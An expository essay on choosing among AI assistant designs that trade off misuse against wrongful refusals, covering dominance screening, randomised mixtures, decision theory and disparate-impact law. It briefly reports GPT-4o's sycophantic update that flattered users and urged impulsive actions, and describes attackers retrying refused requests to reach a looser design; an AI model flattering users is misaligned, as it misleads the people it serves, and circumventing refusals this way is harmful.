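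Reinforcement learning researchers use each side of the theorem to define the "convex hull". *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) defines it as the policies that no mixture of others Pareto-dominates, while *Convex Hull Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) defines it as the policies that are best for some weighted sum. The definitions can differ if a weight may be zero. For example, a design with 4% misuse and 30% refusals would tie with A for someone who cares only about misuse, although A dominates it.

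The condition that the weights form a convex set matters when the analyst uses stakeholders' separate weights. If only the users (0.3) and the regulator (0.8) count, neither ranks B first, but no mixture is better than B for both of them, because B is the best design at 0.6, a weighted average of their two weights. A mixture that both preferred to B would also beat it at 0.6, and none does. An analyst who kept only each party's favourite design would lose a compromise that random assignment can't replace.

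### When randomising is acceptable

The theorem also assumes that stakeholders care only about average harm scores. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, distinguish two ways of judging a policy. One applies the utility function to the average result of many runs, and the other applies it to each run and then averages the utilities. In their example, a commuter can take a taxi, which costs 20 and takes 10 minutes, or a train, which costs 5 and takes 30. A commuter who has a monthly budget and needs to be on time three days out of four can alternate between the two, but a good average doesn't help someone who must be on time every day.

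The two methods give the same answer with a weighted sum, but they may not with a threshold. The stakeholder from the previous section expects users to abandon an assistant that refuses more than 12% of legitimate requests, and adds 5 points of harm above that limit. At a weight of 0.6, C is then the best single design, with a total of 11.8, compared with 12.8 for D, 15.4 for B, 16.8 for E and 17.0 for A. If the limit applies to the average over all traffic, the 60/40 mixture stays within it and has a lower total than C, at 11.4. But if each user always gets the same design, the 60% assigned to B face a 14% refusal rate and may leave. The mixture's total is then 0.6 × 15.4 + 0.4 × 12.8 = 14.4, much worse than C's.

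A developer who wants to mix designs therefore has to decide what to randomise. Assigning each request separately gives all users the same average, but it also lets them retry refused requests. Suppose D answers everything B answers and more. Someone whose request B refuses can resend it until it reaches D, and five attempts give a 92% chance of reaching D. For determined attackers, the misuse score would then be close to D's 20%, not 12.8%. Legitimate users could also resend requests, but they would have to learn to do this or put up with the extra refusals.

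Assigning one design to each conversation prevents the assistant's behaviour from changing halfway through. Rădulescu and colleagues describe mixture policies that choose one policy at the start of each episode and keep it throughout, because switching during an episode is likely to produce erratic behaviour. An assistant that switched from D to B might refuse to finish something it had just started. But an attacker can still retry by opening a new conversation. Assigning one design to each account makes retrying harder, but it gives some customers a stricter assistant indefinitely, purely by chance.

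Randomising seems most acceptable when each harm is small, people can't easily get themselves reassigned, and the stakeholders have agreed to judge the system by its averages. It is harder to defend when a single answer could help someone carry out an attack. The regulator rates the 60/40 mixture only 0.3 points better than C, and if it chose the mixture, it would have to explain why 40% of traffic went to the design it ranks last.

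Randomising once and then deploying the winner to everyone also faces a philosophical objection. The developer would end up with either B or D, never with scores of 12.8 and 9.2. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, proposes that anyone who prefers one lottery to another must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. In his example, a consumer can enter a lottery with two equally likely results: gaining four apples and losing two oranges, or gaining four oranges and losing two apples. On average the consumer gains one of each, which they would certainly like. But they will get only one of the two results, and they have no preference between either result and what they already own.

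An official who can say only that her weight is between 0.3 and 0.8 is in the same position. She doesn't prefer B to C, because C is better at low weights, and she doesn't prefer D to C, because C is better at high ones. By Lederman's principle, she shouldn't prefer a random draw between B (60%) and D (40%) to C either. The standard independence axiom requires that a preference between two lotteries survive when each is combined, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery. Lederman shows that his principle conflicts with this axiom when enough options are incomparable, and he gives up the axiom.

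The official could reply that, at every possible weight, one of B and D is better than C and the draw has a lower expected harm than C. Whether this outweighs the intuition about actual results is open to dispute. The objection is much weaker for divided traffic, because over millions of requests the scores will almost certainly be very close to 12.8 and 9.2, and she prefers that result to C.

### The shortest list that loses nothing

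A developer who can't mix designs may still want to delete C to shorten the list. A shortlist is *lossless* if, at every feasible weight, its best design is as good as the best on the full list. Removing dominated designs is always lossless, because for each removed design, a remaining one is at least as good at every weight. Removing designs that are never best is also lossless, since the best design at each weight stays. Applying both filters together is lossless too. In the running example, with weights from 0.3 to 0.8, the first filter leaves A, B, C and D, and the second leaves A, B and D.

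C can be dropped here because, at every weight, B or D is better than C, although neither is better at all weights. A test that compares designs only two at a time can't detect that C is never the best.

Every lossless list must contain each design that is uniquely optimal at some feasible weight, because no other design does as well at that weight. (If two designs have equal weighted harm at every feasible weight, the analyst first drops one of them.) When harms add up in a weighted sum and the feasible weights form a convex set, the uniquely optimal designs are also sufficient, so they form the only smallest lossless list.

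The proof uses the fact that two designs whose weighted harms differ somewhere in the feasible set can tie only on a thin slice of it, a single point when there are two harms and at most a line when there are three. Every weight therefore has weights without ties arbitrarily close to it, and at each of those one design is uniquely optimal. Because the list of designs is finite, a single design must be uniquely optimal at weights arbitrarily close to the original one. Weighted harm changes continuously with the weight, so that design is also best, or tied for best, at the original weight. The same argument works for curved functions of the weights, such as polynomials, if any two that agree over a small region agree everywhere.

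With separate stakeholder weights, the uniquely optimal designs may not be enough. Suppose three parties each care about only one harm, and the developer has these three designs:

| Design | Misuse | Refusals | Leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Q | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| R | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The party concerned about misuse is indifferent between Q and R, the one concerned about refusals between P and R, and the one concerned about leaks between P and Q. No design is uniquely optimal for any party, so a list of uniquely optimal designs would be empty. Any two of the designs make a lossless list, and which two remain depends on which one the analyst deletes first. If the parties are willing to consider compromise weights as well, all three designs are needed. For example, with weights of 0.5 on misuse, 0.3 on refusals and 0.2 on leaks, the weighted harm is 6 for R, 6.5 for Q and 7.5 for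 P.

When the uniquely optimal designs are sufficient, a developer can also screen designs in batches. Reducing each batch to its uniquely optimal designs, then combining those and reducing them again, gives the same result as screening all the designs at once. But if a design is later withdrawn, one that was removed in screening can become the best. Without B, C would be best at weights from 0.53 to 0.60, and even E would be best from 0.60 to 0.615. This is another reason to follow Siraj and Barbati's advice to keep removed designs on file.

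In reinforcement learning, researchers use the term *coverage set* for a list of possibly optimal policies that includes at least one best policy for every weight. Such a list is especially useful when mixtures count as policies. At a weight of 0.5, every mixture of B and D has a weighted harm of 11, so infinitely many mixtures are possibly optimal, but the developer needs only B and D themselves.

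A lossless list is enough for someone who will eventually settle on a weight and choose the best design for it. If the parties never settle on a weight, deleting C could still matter, because a rule that limits maximum regret may select C.

### Levi and Walley on uncertain probabilities

Decision theorists disagree about a similar question in which the probabilities are uncertain instead of the weights. The philosopher Isaac Levi's rule, E-admissibility, allows only options that have the highest expected utility under at least one probability considered possible. This corresponds to possible optimality. The statistician Peter Walley's rule, maximality, allows every option that no single alternative beats under all of those probabilities, which corresponds to being undominated.

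Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares the rules using the example of a coin whose probability of landing heads is between 0.28 and 0.70. The decision maker has six options, with payoffs in utility. The last two columns below give each option's expected payoff at the two ends of that probability range.

| Option | Heads | Tails | Expected at 0.28 | Expected at 0.70 |
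|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 2.88 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 2.30 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 |

Option 2 is best if the probability of heads is below 0.4, option 3 if it is between 0.4 and two-thirds, and option 1 if it is higher. Levi's rule therefore allows options 1, 2 and 3. Walley's rule also allows option 5, which plays the same role as C. Option 5 is never best, but it beats option 3 when heads is unlikely and option 2 when heads is likely. When the probability of heads is 0.4, it falls only 0.05 short of options 2 and 3.

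Both rules exclude option 6, which is worse than option 1 throughout the range, and option 4, which is worse than option 5. The order of the tests matters for option 4 because only option 5 dominates it. If an analyst first deleted option 5 for never being best and then compared the remaining options in pairs, option 4 would be kept, even though it is never best either.

Levi's side can argue that choosing option 5 is a mistake whatever the true probability is, because at every probability some other option has a higher expected payoff. Troffaes adds that choosing option 2 with a probability of 20% and option 3 with a probability of 80% gives an expected payoff of 2.4 on both heads and tails, compared with 2.35 from option 5. No such mixture can have a higher expected payoff on both heads and tails than an option that Levi allows. Each option he allows is best at some probability, and at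 that probability no alternative has a higher expected payoff, so no average of the alternatives does either.

Walley starts by comparing options in pairs. A person prefers one option to another if they would pay something to switch to it, whichever of the possible probabilities is correct. Nobody holding option 5 would pay to switch to any of the other five on those terms. Option 3 might be worth only 2.28, option 2 only 1.20 and option 1 only 1.12. It seems odd to tell this person that option 5 is irrational without being able to name a better option. Option 5 also has the highest guaranteed expected payoff of the six, which could appeal to someone cautious.

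The mixture argument applies here only if mixing is possible. Troffaes notes that the two rules always agree when there are only two options or when the decision maker can randomise freely. He suggests that option 5 should perhaps not count as optimal, but concludes that the right rule depends on the decision maker's goals and how much computation the problem requires.

For AI designs, Levi's position is convincing when one person is unsure of her own weight but will learn it before choosing, because C will then turn out to be worse than B or D. It is also convincing when the developer can divide traffic without the problems described above. With several stakeholders, there may be no true weight to learn. Applying Levi's rule only to the users' and the regulator's own weights would exclude B, even though no other design or mixture is better for both parties. Walley's rule keeps B as a possible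 compromise, but it also keeps C, which both parties would give up for the mixture if it were available.

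## When removing dominated designs is justified

Levi and Walley disagree about C, but both would remove E, because B beats it at every weight. The case for deleting a dominated design rests on five premises:

1. The table includes every harm that matters to the stakeholders.
2. The scores are accurate.
3. The stakeholders' true utility function belongs to the family.
4. The developer will choose one design and stay with it.
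5. A design's value does not depend on which other designs are on the list.

If the list is finite and the premises hold, deleting every dominated design leaves the best attainable utility unchanged at every feasible weight. To see why, let X be a best design at some feasible weight. If nothing dominates X, it stays on the list. If Y dominates X, then Y is at least as good as X at that weight, so Y is also a best design there. The same reasoning applies if Z dominates Y, and because the list is finite, repeating it eventually reaches a best design that nothing dominates, which stays on the list.

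This chain can't return to an earlier design. Z is at least as good as Y everywhere, and Y is at least as good as X everywhere and better somewhere, so Z also dominates X. On a finite list, the chain must end at a design that no other design dominates. That design stays on the list and is as good as X at the chosen weight.

Screening out dominated designs could leave none if the list is infinite. Suppose there were a design with 5 + 1/*k* points of each harm for every positive whole number *k*. The design for *k* + 1 would dominate the design for *k*, so the screen would remove them all.

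The proof is only about numbers in a table. The premises connect those numbers to the actual decision, and each of them can fail.

### A harm missing from the table

Suppose the developer measures privacy leaks after the screen and finds that B leaks personal data in 6% of test conversations and E in 1%. Let *p* be the weight on leaks, with the rest divided equally between misuse and refusals. B's weighted harm is 11(1 − *p*) + 6*p* and E's is 12.5(1 − *p*) + *p*, so E is better once *p* exceeds 1.5/6.5, or about 23%. The threshold is 19% if the remaining weight is divided between misuse and refusals in the regulator's ratio of four to one, and 25% if it is divided in the users' ratio.

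Some dominated designs are more likely than others to become undominated when a new harm is added to the table. Suppose the developer also has an early prototype, F, that answers 40% of misuse requests and refuses 24% of legitimate ones. All five other designs dominate F, while only B dominates E. If scores on the new harm are independent of the old ones and never tie, E has a one-in-two chance of becoming undominated, because it only has to beat B on the new harm. F has to beat all five other designs, so its chance is one in six.

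According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025 made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that its offline evaluations had generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI had told testers to focus on tone and style and had not explicitly asked them to check for sycophancy. On the measures OpenAI relied on, which did not include sycophancy, the update might well have dominated the version it replaced.

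Willison thinks the biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and user tests over the experts' impressions. An analyst can use such impressions to find a missing harm. If someone who knows the designs well prefers E to B, the reason isn't in the table, so the analyst should ask for it and add it as a column if it holds up.

Averaging can also hide a harm that the developer did measure. *MERCI Cards* (Komarla and Szymanski, 2026) proposes a procedure for selecting language models and documenting the choice. The researchers applied it at Redo.io, a nonprofit whose software drafts statistical evidence reports for court filings about racial disparities in California. A language model judge scored 11 configurations on nine criteria, and the researchers recorded time and cost. The winner, a version of Claude Opus with a high reasoning setting, had a mean judge score of 0.92, took 55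 seconds and cost 8 cents per report. Opus with no reasoning also scored 0.92, but took 40 seconds and cost 6 cents.

A dominance screen on those three averages would have removed the winner. It won because the researchers rescaled all nine criteria and weighted one of them, the comparison of statistical methods that disagree, five times as heavily as the others. Keeping the winner would have required screening on the nine separate criteria, which would probably have left more candidates.

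Planners have long worried about harms their models omit. *Modeling to Generate Alternatives* (1982), a paper on land use planning, points out that plans with nearly equal scores on the modelled issues can differ drastically, and that some may be much better on the issues left out. Zechman and Ranjithan raise the same concern in the title of their paper *Are the "Best" Solutions to a Real Optimization Problem Always Found in the Noninferior Set?*, where "noninferior" means undominated. The remedy in this literature is to look for a few alternatives that do well on the modelled objectives and differ substantially from one another.

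### Scores that are not comparable

Sampling error can make a design look dominated when it isn't, as the section on Pareto dominance showed. Unequal testing can do the same, however many prompts the developer uses. Suppose testers spend two weeks trying to get misuse answers out of E and two days on B. They record misuse rates of 9% for E and 8% for B, but with two weeks on B they would have reached 10%. B would then have more misuse and fewer refusals than E, so neither would dominate. The regulator would prefer E, with a weighted harm of 10.4 to B's 10.8.

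Salo and Hämäläinen recommend examining every option equally thoroughly. They define treatment of two options as fair when each is equally likely to be wrongly chosen over the other, and show in a simple model that this almost always requires the estimates of both options to have the same distribution of errors. For AI designs, that means using the same prompts, testers, time limits and judge for every design.

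Komarla and Szymanski's study shows how hard this standard can be to meet. Their text describes one GPT judge for all 11 configurations, but their results table lists Opus as the judge of the three GPT configurations. If the table is right, the scores come from two judges, which may differ in strictness. Otherwise, a GPT model judged other GPT models, and judges tend to favour models from their own family.

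Either problem could affect close comparisons. Sonnet without reasoning appears to dominate GPT with medium reasoning, because it is faster and cheaper and scores 0.85 to GPT's 0.81. But in a later test of the winning configuration, the judge gave 1.00 on three criteria where human experts averaged 0.80. The 0.04 gap between the two configurations is small compared with that 0.20 discrepancy, so an analyst shouldn't remove the GPT configuration on this evidence. She could have both judges score both configurations and have human experts score a sample.

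### Preferences outside the family

The analyst may also have set the limits on the weights too narrowly. The statement that misuse matters at least as much as refusals left only A and B. If the users' weight of 0.3 is right, the best remaining design is B, with a weighted harm of 12.2, compared with 7.4 for D, which was removed.

Salo and Hämäläinen suggest working in stages when there are many options. The analyst starts with ranges wide enough to contain the true values almost certainly and removes only dominated options. Salo and Hämäläinen advise against a stricter rule for excluding options at this stage, because later answers might favour an option already deleted. The analyst can then narrow the ranges for the remaining options, for example to ones that have a 50% chance of containing the true values. She should record which statements each deletion depended on. Deleting D depends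 on a judgment about misuse and refusals, while deleting E requires only that less of each harm is better.

A few utility functions don't even give a higher value whenever a score improves. Kaliszewski (2024), in *On non-Pareto efficiency*, argues that people sometimes care about the balance between criteria and proposes functions that reward it. One version multiplies the sum of an option's scores by a constant ρ and adds the lowest score. If ρ is negative, raising any score except the lowest reduces the option's utility.

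Kaliszewski applies this to the Human Development Index, which ranks countries by life expectancy, education and income. Norway is ahead on all three indicators, with 0.973, 0.934 and 0.978 against the United Kingdom's 0.935, 0.928 and 0.924. But with ρ = −0.2, the United Kingdom scores 0.366 and Norway 0.357, because the United Kingdom's indicators are closer together.

It is hard to see why anyone should accept this ranking. By the same formula, Norway could improve its position by shortening its citizens' lives. A stakeholder who wanted misuse and refusals balanced in this way would sometimes welcome extra refusals that helped nobody. Objections to inequality between groups of people are different, and the gap column described earlier covers them. If a stakeholder says that balance between harms matters, the analyst should ask what goes wrong without it. The answer may be a threshold or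 another harm she can measure.

### Using several designs together

There is no reason to include E in a random mixture, because replacing it with B would improve the mixture. But E can be useful in combinations that take advantage of which requests each design fails on.

Suppose A to D use one filter at different settings, so that a stricter design refuses everything a looser one refuses. Requiring two of them to agree before the assistant answers would only reproduce the stricter design. E uses a different filter and would refuse three-quarters of the 8% of misuse requests that B answers. E would also refuse 16% of legitimate requests, and B would refuse 12 of those 16 percentage points too. An assistant that answers only when both B and E would answer would therefore answer 2% of misuse requests and refuse 14 + 4 = 18% of legitimate requests.

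This combination dominates A. It reduces the regulator's weighted harm from 8.0 to 5.2 and the developer's from 11 to 10, although the users still prefer D. Compared with B alone, it removes 6 points of misuse and adds 4 points of refusals, so it is better at any weight on misuse above 0.4. This result depends on how much of B's misuse E would refuse and how many legitimate requests E would refuse that B would have answered, not on E's own misuse score of 9%. If E failed on the same requests as B, the combination would have B's misuse and E's refusals, and would be worse than B.

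The developer could also send different kinds of requests to different designs. Suppose a fifth of legitimate requests are medical. B refuses 30% of these and 10% of the rest, or 14% overall, while E refuses 8% and 18%, or 16% overall. Sending medical requests to E and everything else to B gives a refusal rate of 9.6%. If a fifth of misuse requests also look medical, and each design's misuse rate is the same for both kinds, the misuse score is 8.2%. The combination dominates C, even though it includes a dominated design. These figures assume the system always recognises a medical request, and an attacker might learn to disguise other requests as medical.

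The remedy is to treat each combination as a design with its own scores, and to add the promising ones to the list before screening. A developer that has kept the results for each prompt can calculate how often any two designs would both have answered, without testing every pair from scratch. It should start with pairs built on different models or filters, because settings of the same filter are likely to fail on the same prompts. It should also count the cost of running two designs on every request.

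### Keeping a fallback

A developer that deploys only one design may still have to replace it. Suppose designs A to D share a base model, and after launch researchers find that all four leak personal data in 6% of conversations. E, built on another model, leaks in 1%. If the stakeholders weight leaks at 0.30 and misuse and refusals at 0.35 each, E has the lowest weighted harm at 9.05, compared with 9.50 for B and D, 9.85 for C and 11.60 for A.

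If the developer has deleted E, it is 0.45 points worse off until it can rebuild the design. At these weights, that is as bad as 1.29 additional points of refusals, or about 12,700 wrongful refusals a day with the traffic assumed earlier. Over a 60-day rebuild, that adds up to about 760,000. Even if the developer thought such a discovery had only a 10% chance, it should have kept E unless doing so was worse than 76,000 wrongful refusals. Storing an existing model is usually much less bad than that.

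On April 28, 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing a sycophantic update to GPT-4o that it had released three days earlier, and put an earlier version back into service. To have this kind of fallback, a developer needs a copy of the older model that it can run, with matching instructions and filters, not just its test results. If the developer rents the model from another company, it may also need an assurance that the model will remain available.

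### Scores that depend on the list

Everything so far has used fixed units, so deleting one design left the scores of the others unchanged. Under min-max normalisation, the stretching of scores in the three-car example, deleting a design can change the other scores, because the best candidate on each harm scores 0 and the worst scores 1. The table shows each design's average score across the two harms, with and without the prototype F. Lower scores are better.

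| Design | Without F | With F |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | **0.40** | 0.33 |
| C | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| D | 0.50 | **0.22** |
| E | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| F | – | 1.00 |

Adding F changes the choice from B to D, although F is worst or tied for worst on both harms and nobody would deploy it. F extends the misuse scale from 4–20% to 4–40%, so one percentage point of misuse shrinks from a sixteenth of the scale to a thirty-sixth, while the refusal scale stays the same. When the supposedly equal weights are converted to percentage points, the weight on misuse falls from 0.58 to 0.38. B is best at 0.58 and D at 0.38.

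Komarla and Szymanski normalise across all candidates in this way before applying their weights, which may have affected their result. Opus with high reasoning won with 11.94 points, ahead of Opus without reasoning at 11.60. Five of the other configurations were worse than the winner on mean judge score, time and cost. The slowest took 274 seconds and cost 34 cents, which widened both scales so much that the extra 15 seconds and 2 cents the winner needed compared with Opus without reasoning made little difference to the scores.

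Without those five configurations, the longest time is 55 seconds and the highest cost is 8 cents. The original winner's disadvantage grows from 0.06 to 0.50 points in time and from 0.06 to 0.33 in cost. Opus without reasoning would then win by about 0.37 points. This calculation uses rounded figures and assumes that none of the five had the best or worst score on any of the nine criteria. The choice between two similar settings of one model mattered little, but the same formula could also decide between a strict design and a permissive one.

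Ties cause a related problem. If all candidates have the same score on a criterion, the normalisation formula divides by zero, and the MERCI procedure drops the criterion. If a new candidate then differs from the others by a tenth of a point, that difference spans the whole normalised scale and gets the criterion's full weight.

Removing dominated designs before normalising would solve the problem with F, but not the general problem. Suppose the developer adds design G, which answers 60% of misuse and refuses 1% of legitimate requests. Nothing dominates G, because it has the fewest refusals, but it is best only for someone whose weight on misuse is below about 0.02. After normalisation, including G also changes the choice from B to D.

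The developer can prevent any design from changing how the others compare by fixing the two ends of each scale before looking at the candidates. The scales could run from 0% to 100%, or up to the highest level the stakeholders would consider. Each design's score then depends only on its own measurements. The ends still affect what a weight means, so the developer should choose them before asking for weights.

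If the stakeholders have already weighed the swing from the worst candidate to the best on each harm, the analyst has to convert their weights whenever those extremes change. For example, equal weights given with F on the list become 0.31 for misuse and 0.69 for refusals after F is removed. D then remains the best design, as it should, because the stakeholders' preferences haven't changed.

People's own judgments can also depend on which designs are listed. Kaliszewski cites behavioural research suggesting that people find an option more attractive when it lies between others than when it is an extreme. D has the most misuse of the five designs, but with G on the list it lies between B and G, so a stakeholder might find D more attractive even though its harms haven't changed. Asking stakeholders about two designs at a time should reduce this effect.

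### Filters and choice rules

If several designs remain after screening, the developer needs a rule for choosing one. Some rules could pick a design that a stricter filter would have removed. The table compares removing dominated designs with removing every design that is not possibly optimal, for weights that fill an interval. "Kept" means that the best result under the rule is still available after the removal or, for shares, that the shares don't change.

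| Choice rule | Removing dominated designs | Removing designs that are never best |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest weighted harm at one feasible weight | Kept | Kept |
| Lowest worst-case weighted harm | Kept | Can be lost |
| Lowest maximum regret | Kept | Can be lost |
| Share of weights at which a design ranks first | Kept | Kept |
| Share of weights at which a design ranks first or second | Can change | Can change |
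| Weighted score after min-max normalisation | Can change | Can change |

Removing dominated designs is safe for the worst-case rule because every deleted design has a remaining rival that is at least as good at every weight, so the rival's worst case is at least as good too. Removal is also safe for the regret rule, which compares each design with the best candidate at each weight. The proof at the start of this section shows that removal doesn't change the best attainable result at any weight, so the remaining designs keep the same regret. A deleted design's maximum regret is at least as high as that of the rival that dominates it.

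Removing designs that are never best can remove the one that a cautious rule would select. For weights from 0.3 to 0.8, C is never best, but its maximum regret of 4.4 points is the lowest of the five designs, and B's is next at 4.8. If the regulator's weight were 0.7 instead of 0.8, C would also have the lowest worst-case harm, at 12.1 compared with B's 12.2. In Troffaes' coin example, removing option 5 would reduce the best guaranteed expected payoff from 2.35 to 2.28 and raise the lowest maximum regret from 0.53 to 0.60.

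Salo and Hämäläinen criticize a method called SMAA, which recommends the option that is best over the largest share of weights. SMAA can never recommend an option that does reasonably well at every weight but is best at none, and they consider this approach a rather optimistic way to deal with incomplete information.

Neither filter changes first-place shares, because a deleted design is best on at most a negligible part of the interval. The filters can change lower rankings, however. Removing E raises the share of weights between 0.3 and 0.8 at which C ranks first or second from 42% to 44%. Removing C as well raises the same share for A from 38% to 44% and for D from 47% to 56%. Either filter could therefore change the recommendation of a rule that gives points for second place.

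Even the rules marked "kept" may select a different design if the developer withdraws an undominated one. Without D, B has the lowest maximum regret, at 1.3 points, instead of C. Salo and Hämäläinen advise against choosing by maximum regret if such reversals are unacceptable. The worst-case rule doesn't have this problem because it uses only each design's own scores.

The developer should therefore agree on a choice rule with the stakeholders before using the stricter filter. If they might fall back on a cautious rule, the developer should remove only dominated designs.

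### Delete, set aside or keep

A developer can permanently delete a dominated design if it could easily recreate the design or would almost never want it again. Another setting of B's filter meets the first condition, because the developer can restore it from a written record of the threshold. F probably meets the second, because D's rate of answering misuse requests is 20 points lower than F's and its rate of refusing legitimate requests is 22 points lower. A developer would prefer F only if it were far better on some unmeasured harm.

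For most other dominated designs, the developer should follow Siraj and Barbati's advice and keep them on file. The MERCI card is a good model for the record, although its scoring rule is not a good model for choosing designs. Komarla and Szymanski issue a card for every round of testing, including rounds that end without a release, and list every candidate with its scores, time and cost. They point out that a configuration abandoned in one round is worth knowing about when somebody proposes a similar one later. For a dominated design, the developer should also record which designs dominate it and which statements about weights the dominance depends on, and keep the result for each prompt and a working copy of the design. The developer has reason to look at the file again if a score is revised, the range of weights widens, or a dominating design is lost.

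The list that stakeholders see should keep a few near-dominated designs, which lose to another design by only a small margin. Willis and Petraglia (1987) remark drily in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives* that analysts have "most considerately spared" decision makers the distraction of reviewing other solutions. Stakeholders may notice a harm that the analyst never thought to measure, but only if they see an alternative design without it.

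*Modeling to Generate Alternatives* describes the Hop, Skip and Jump method, which can be used to select these designs. It looks for solutions that meet a target on every modelled objective and differ as much as possible from those already found. For the chat assistants, the target might be to come within two points of an undominated design on each harm, which E does. For any weight between the users' and the regulator's, E's weighted harm is at most 1.7 points higher than B's, so a fairly small unmeasured advantage could make up the difference. If E runs on a different model or filter from B, the developer should keep it on the list. If E is only a worse setting of B's own filter, the developer can remove it and note it in one line of the record.

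## Searching for designs that dominate the current ones

Design A was undominated until someone proposed having the assistant answer only when both B and E would. This combination has less misuse and fewer refusals than A. A design is undominated only relative to the others on the list, so its status depends on how many designs the developer has built. If the scores on two harms are independent, a given design has a 46% chance of being undominated in a list of five, but only a 1.4% chance in a list of 500. A developer that favors its current design can therefore make it more likely to remain undominated by building few alternatives.

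A similar problem has come up in US anti-discrimination law for decades. A firm can be liable for a harmful practice if a less harmful one would have served it equally well. Someone therefore has to look for the alternative, and a court has to decide what counts as finding one.

### The less discriminatory alternative

Under disparate impact doctrine, a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful even if nobody meant to discriminate. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) sets out the three steps of such a claim under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment.

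1. The plaintiff shows that the practice has a markedly worse effect on a protected group. If a hiring model passes 50% of men and 35% of women, women pass at 70% of the men's rate, which is below the four-fifths that serves as a rough legal guideline.
2. The employer shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need, for example because the model predicts job performance well.
3. The plaintiff shows that the employer could have used a *less discriminatory alternative*, meaning one that meets the same need with a smaller disparity and without undue hardship.

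A plaintiff who fails at the third step loses the case. If accuracy represents the business need, the plaintiff's alternative has to dominate the employer's model on two harms, errors and disparity. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) describes the same sequence for lending and housing.

The disparate-impact doctrine has lost much of its federal support. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to deprioritise enforcing it. His order doesn't repeal Title VII, to which Congress added disparate-impact claims in 1991, so workers can still sue. Some states have increased their support. New Jersey's attorney general published guidance on algorithmic discrimination in January 2025, and Laufer and colleagues list it among the statements in which officials tell firms to search for alternatives.

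How much a firm must spend on the search was unclear even before the order. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) finds no consistent answer in the statutes, case law or guidance. Hays and colleagues note that the federal housing department stressed in 2020 that firms need not accept "materially greater costs", but said in 2023 that an alternative doesn't fail merely because it costs somewhat more.

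### Equally accurate models with different disparities

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and half of each group would repay. One model wrongly approves 20 men and wrongly rejects 20 women. It classifies 160 of the 200 applicants correctly and approves 70 men and 30 women. Another model wrongly approves ten applicants and wrongly rejects ten in each group. It also classifies 160 applicants correctly, but it approves 50 men and 50 women.

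Two runs of the same training program can produce equally accurate models with different disparities, which researchers call *model multiplicity*. This happens because training usually involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples or the choice of training records, and each run optimizes for accuracy without regard to who bears the remaining errors. A lender may therefore be able to reduce a disparity just by training more models and choosing among them.

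However, a court can't accept a model just because it has better numbers. Laufer and colleagues give the example of a rule that approves only the people in the lender's old records who repaid, plus everyone who applied after the launch. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no disparity on the new data, but it would be useless for the next applicant. A large neural network can get similar results by memorising its training data. Developers guard against this by testing models on data they set aside, but by the time a case reaches court, both sides may have seen all the data.

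Laufer and colleagues define a less discriminatory algorithm as one that a court can reasonably project will be at least as accurate as the original and have a significantly smaller disparity. If both models are of the same type, such as two decision trees of equal depth, the court can fairly base this projection on their measured scores. If the plaintiff offers a complex network in place of a simple regression, the court also has to judge whether the network would do as well on new applicants.

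The timing of the data also matters. Suppose a lender trains two models that look identical in every test and picks one arbitrarily. A year later, the records of actual applicants suggest that the other model would have had a smaller disparity. Laufer and colleagues argue that a court judging the lender's past conduct should use only the data available before launch, since the lender couldn't have foreseen the later results. Otherwise, a plaintiff could search through many equally good models for one that happened to look better afterwards. But a court deciding which model the lender should use from now on would do better with all the data. Laufer and colleagues leave open how a court should reconcile these two aims.

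### Whether a better model exists and can be found

Only a firm with a very accurate model can correctly reply that a smaller disparity would necessarily reduce accuracy. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, and 50% of the men and 30% of the women would repay. A perfect model would approve exactly those people, leaving a gap of 20 percentage points in approval rates. Laufer and colleagues measure a model's usefulness as the share of good applicants (those who would repay) it approves, minus λ times the share of bad applicants it approves, where λ is the relative weight given to approving bad applicants. With λ = 1, the way to close the gap with the least loss of usefulness is to approve 200 women who would not repay. They are a sixth of all bad applicants, so usefulness falls from 1 to 0.83.

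For any model that scores 0.83 or less, there is a rule with no gap that is at least as useful. A model that approves 80% of good applicants and 20% of bad ones scores 0.60, well below that limit. But the proof uses rules that require knowing who will repay, so it doesn't show that the lender could have trained a model with no gap that is at least as useful.

Firms might also object that the search is too hard. Laufer and colleagues prove that even checking whether a better model exists is computationally intractable in general. But they also prove that a firm with full information about its applicants could efficiently get very close to the smallest possible disparity. If the law asks only for a meaningful improvement, the difficulty of finding the best model is a weak defence.

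To test a simple search, they trained 10,000 models for each method on two public datasets. They repeatedly drew 100 of these models, picked the one with the smallest disparity on one set of data, and measured that model's disparity on another. The table compares the chosen model with the average of the 100 on the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year.

| Model and search | Change in disparity (points) | Change in usefulness (points) |
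|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, resampled data | −4.5 | −1.1 |
| Logistic regression, resampled data | −1.7 | −1.9 |
| Random forest, new random seeds | −0.6 | +1.3 |
| Random forest, resampled data | −1.0 | +1.2 |

All four reductions in disparity were statistically significant. Only the random forests clearly satisfied both parts of the definition, and their reductions were the smallest. The regression became less useful, and the decision tree may have too, but the estimate was too uncertain to tell. The search produced no significant reduction on the second dataset, German Credit, which is much smaller and had a tiny initial disparity.

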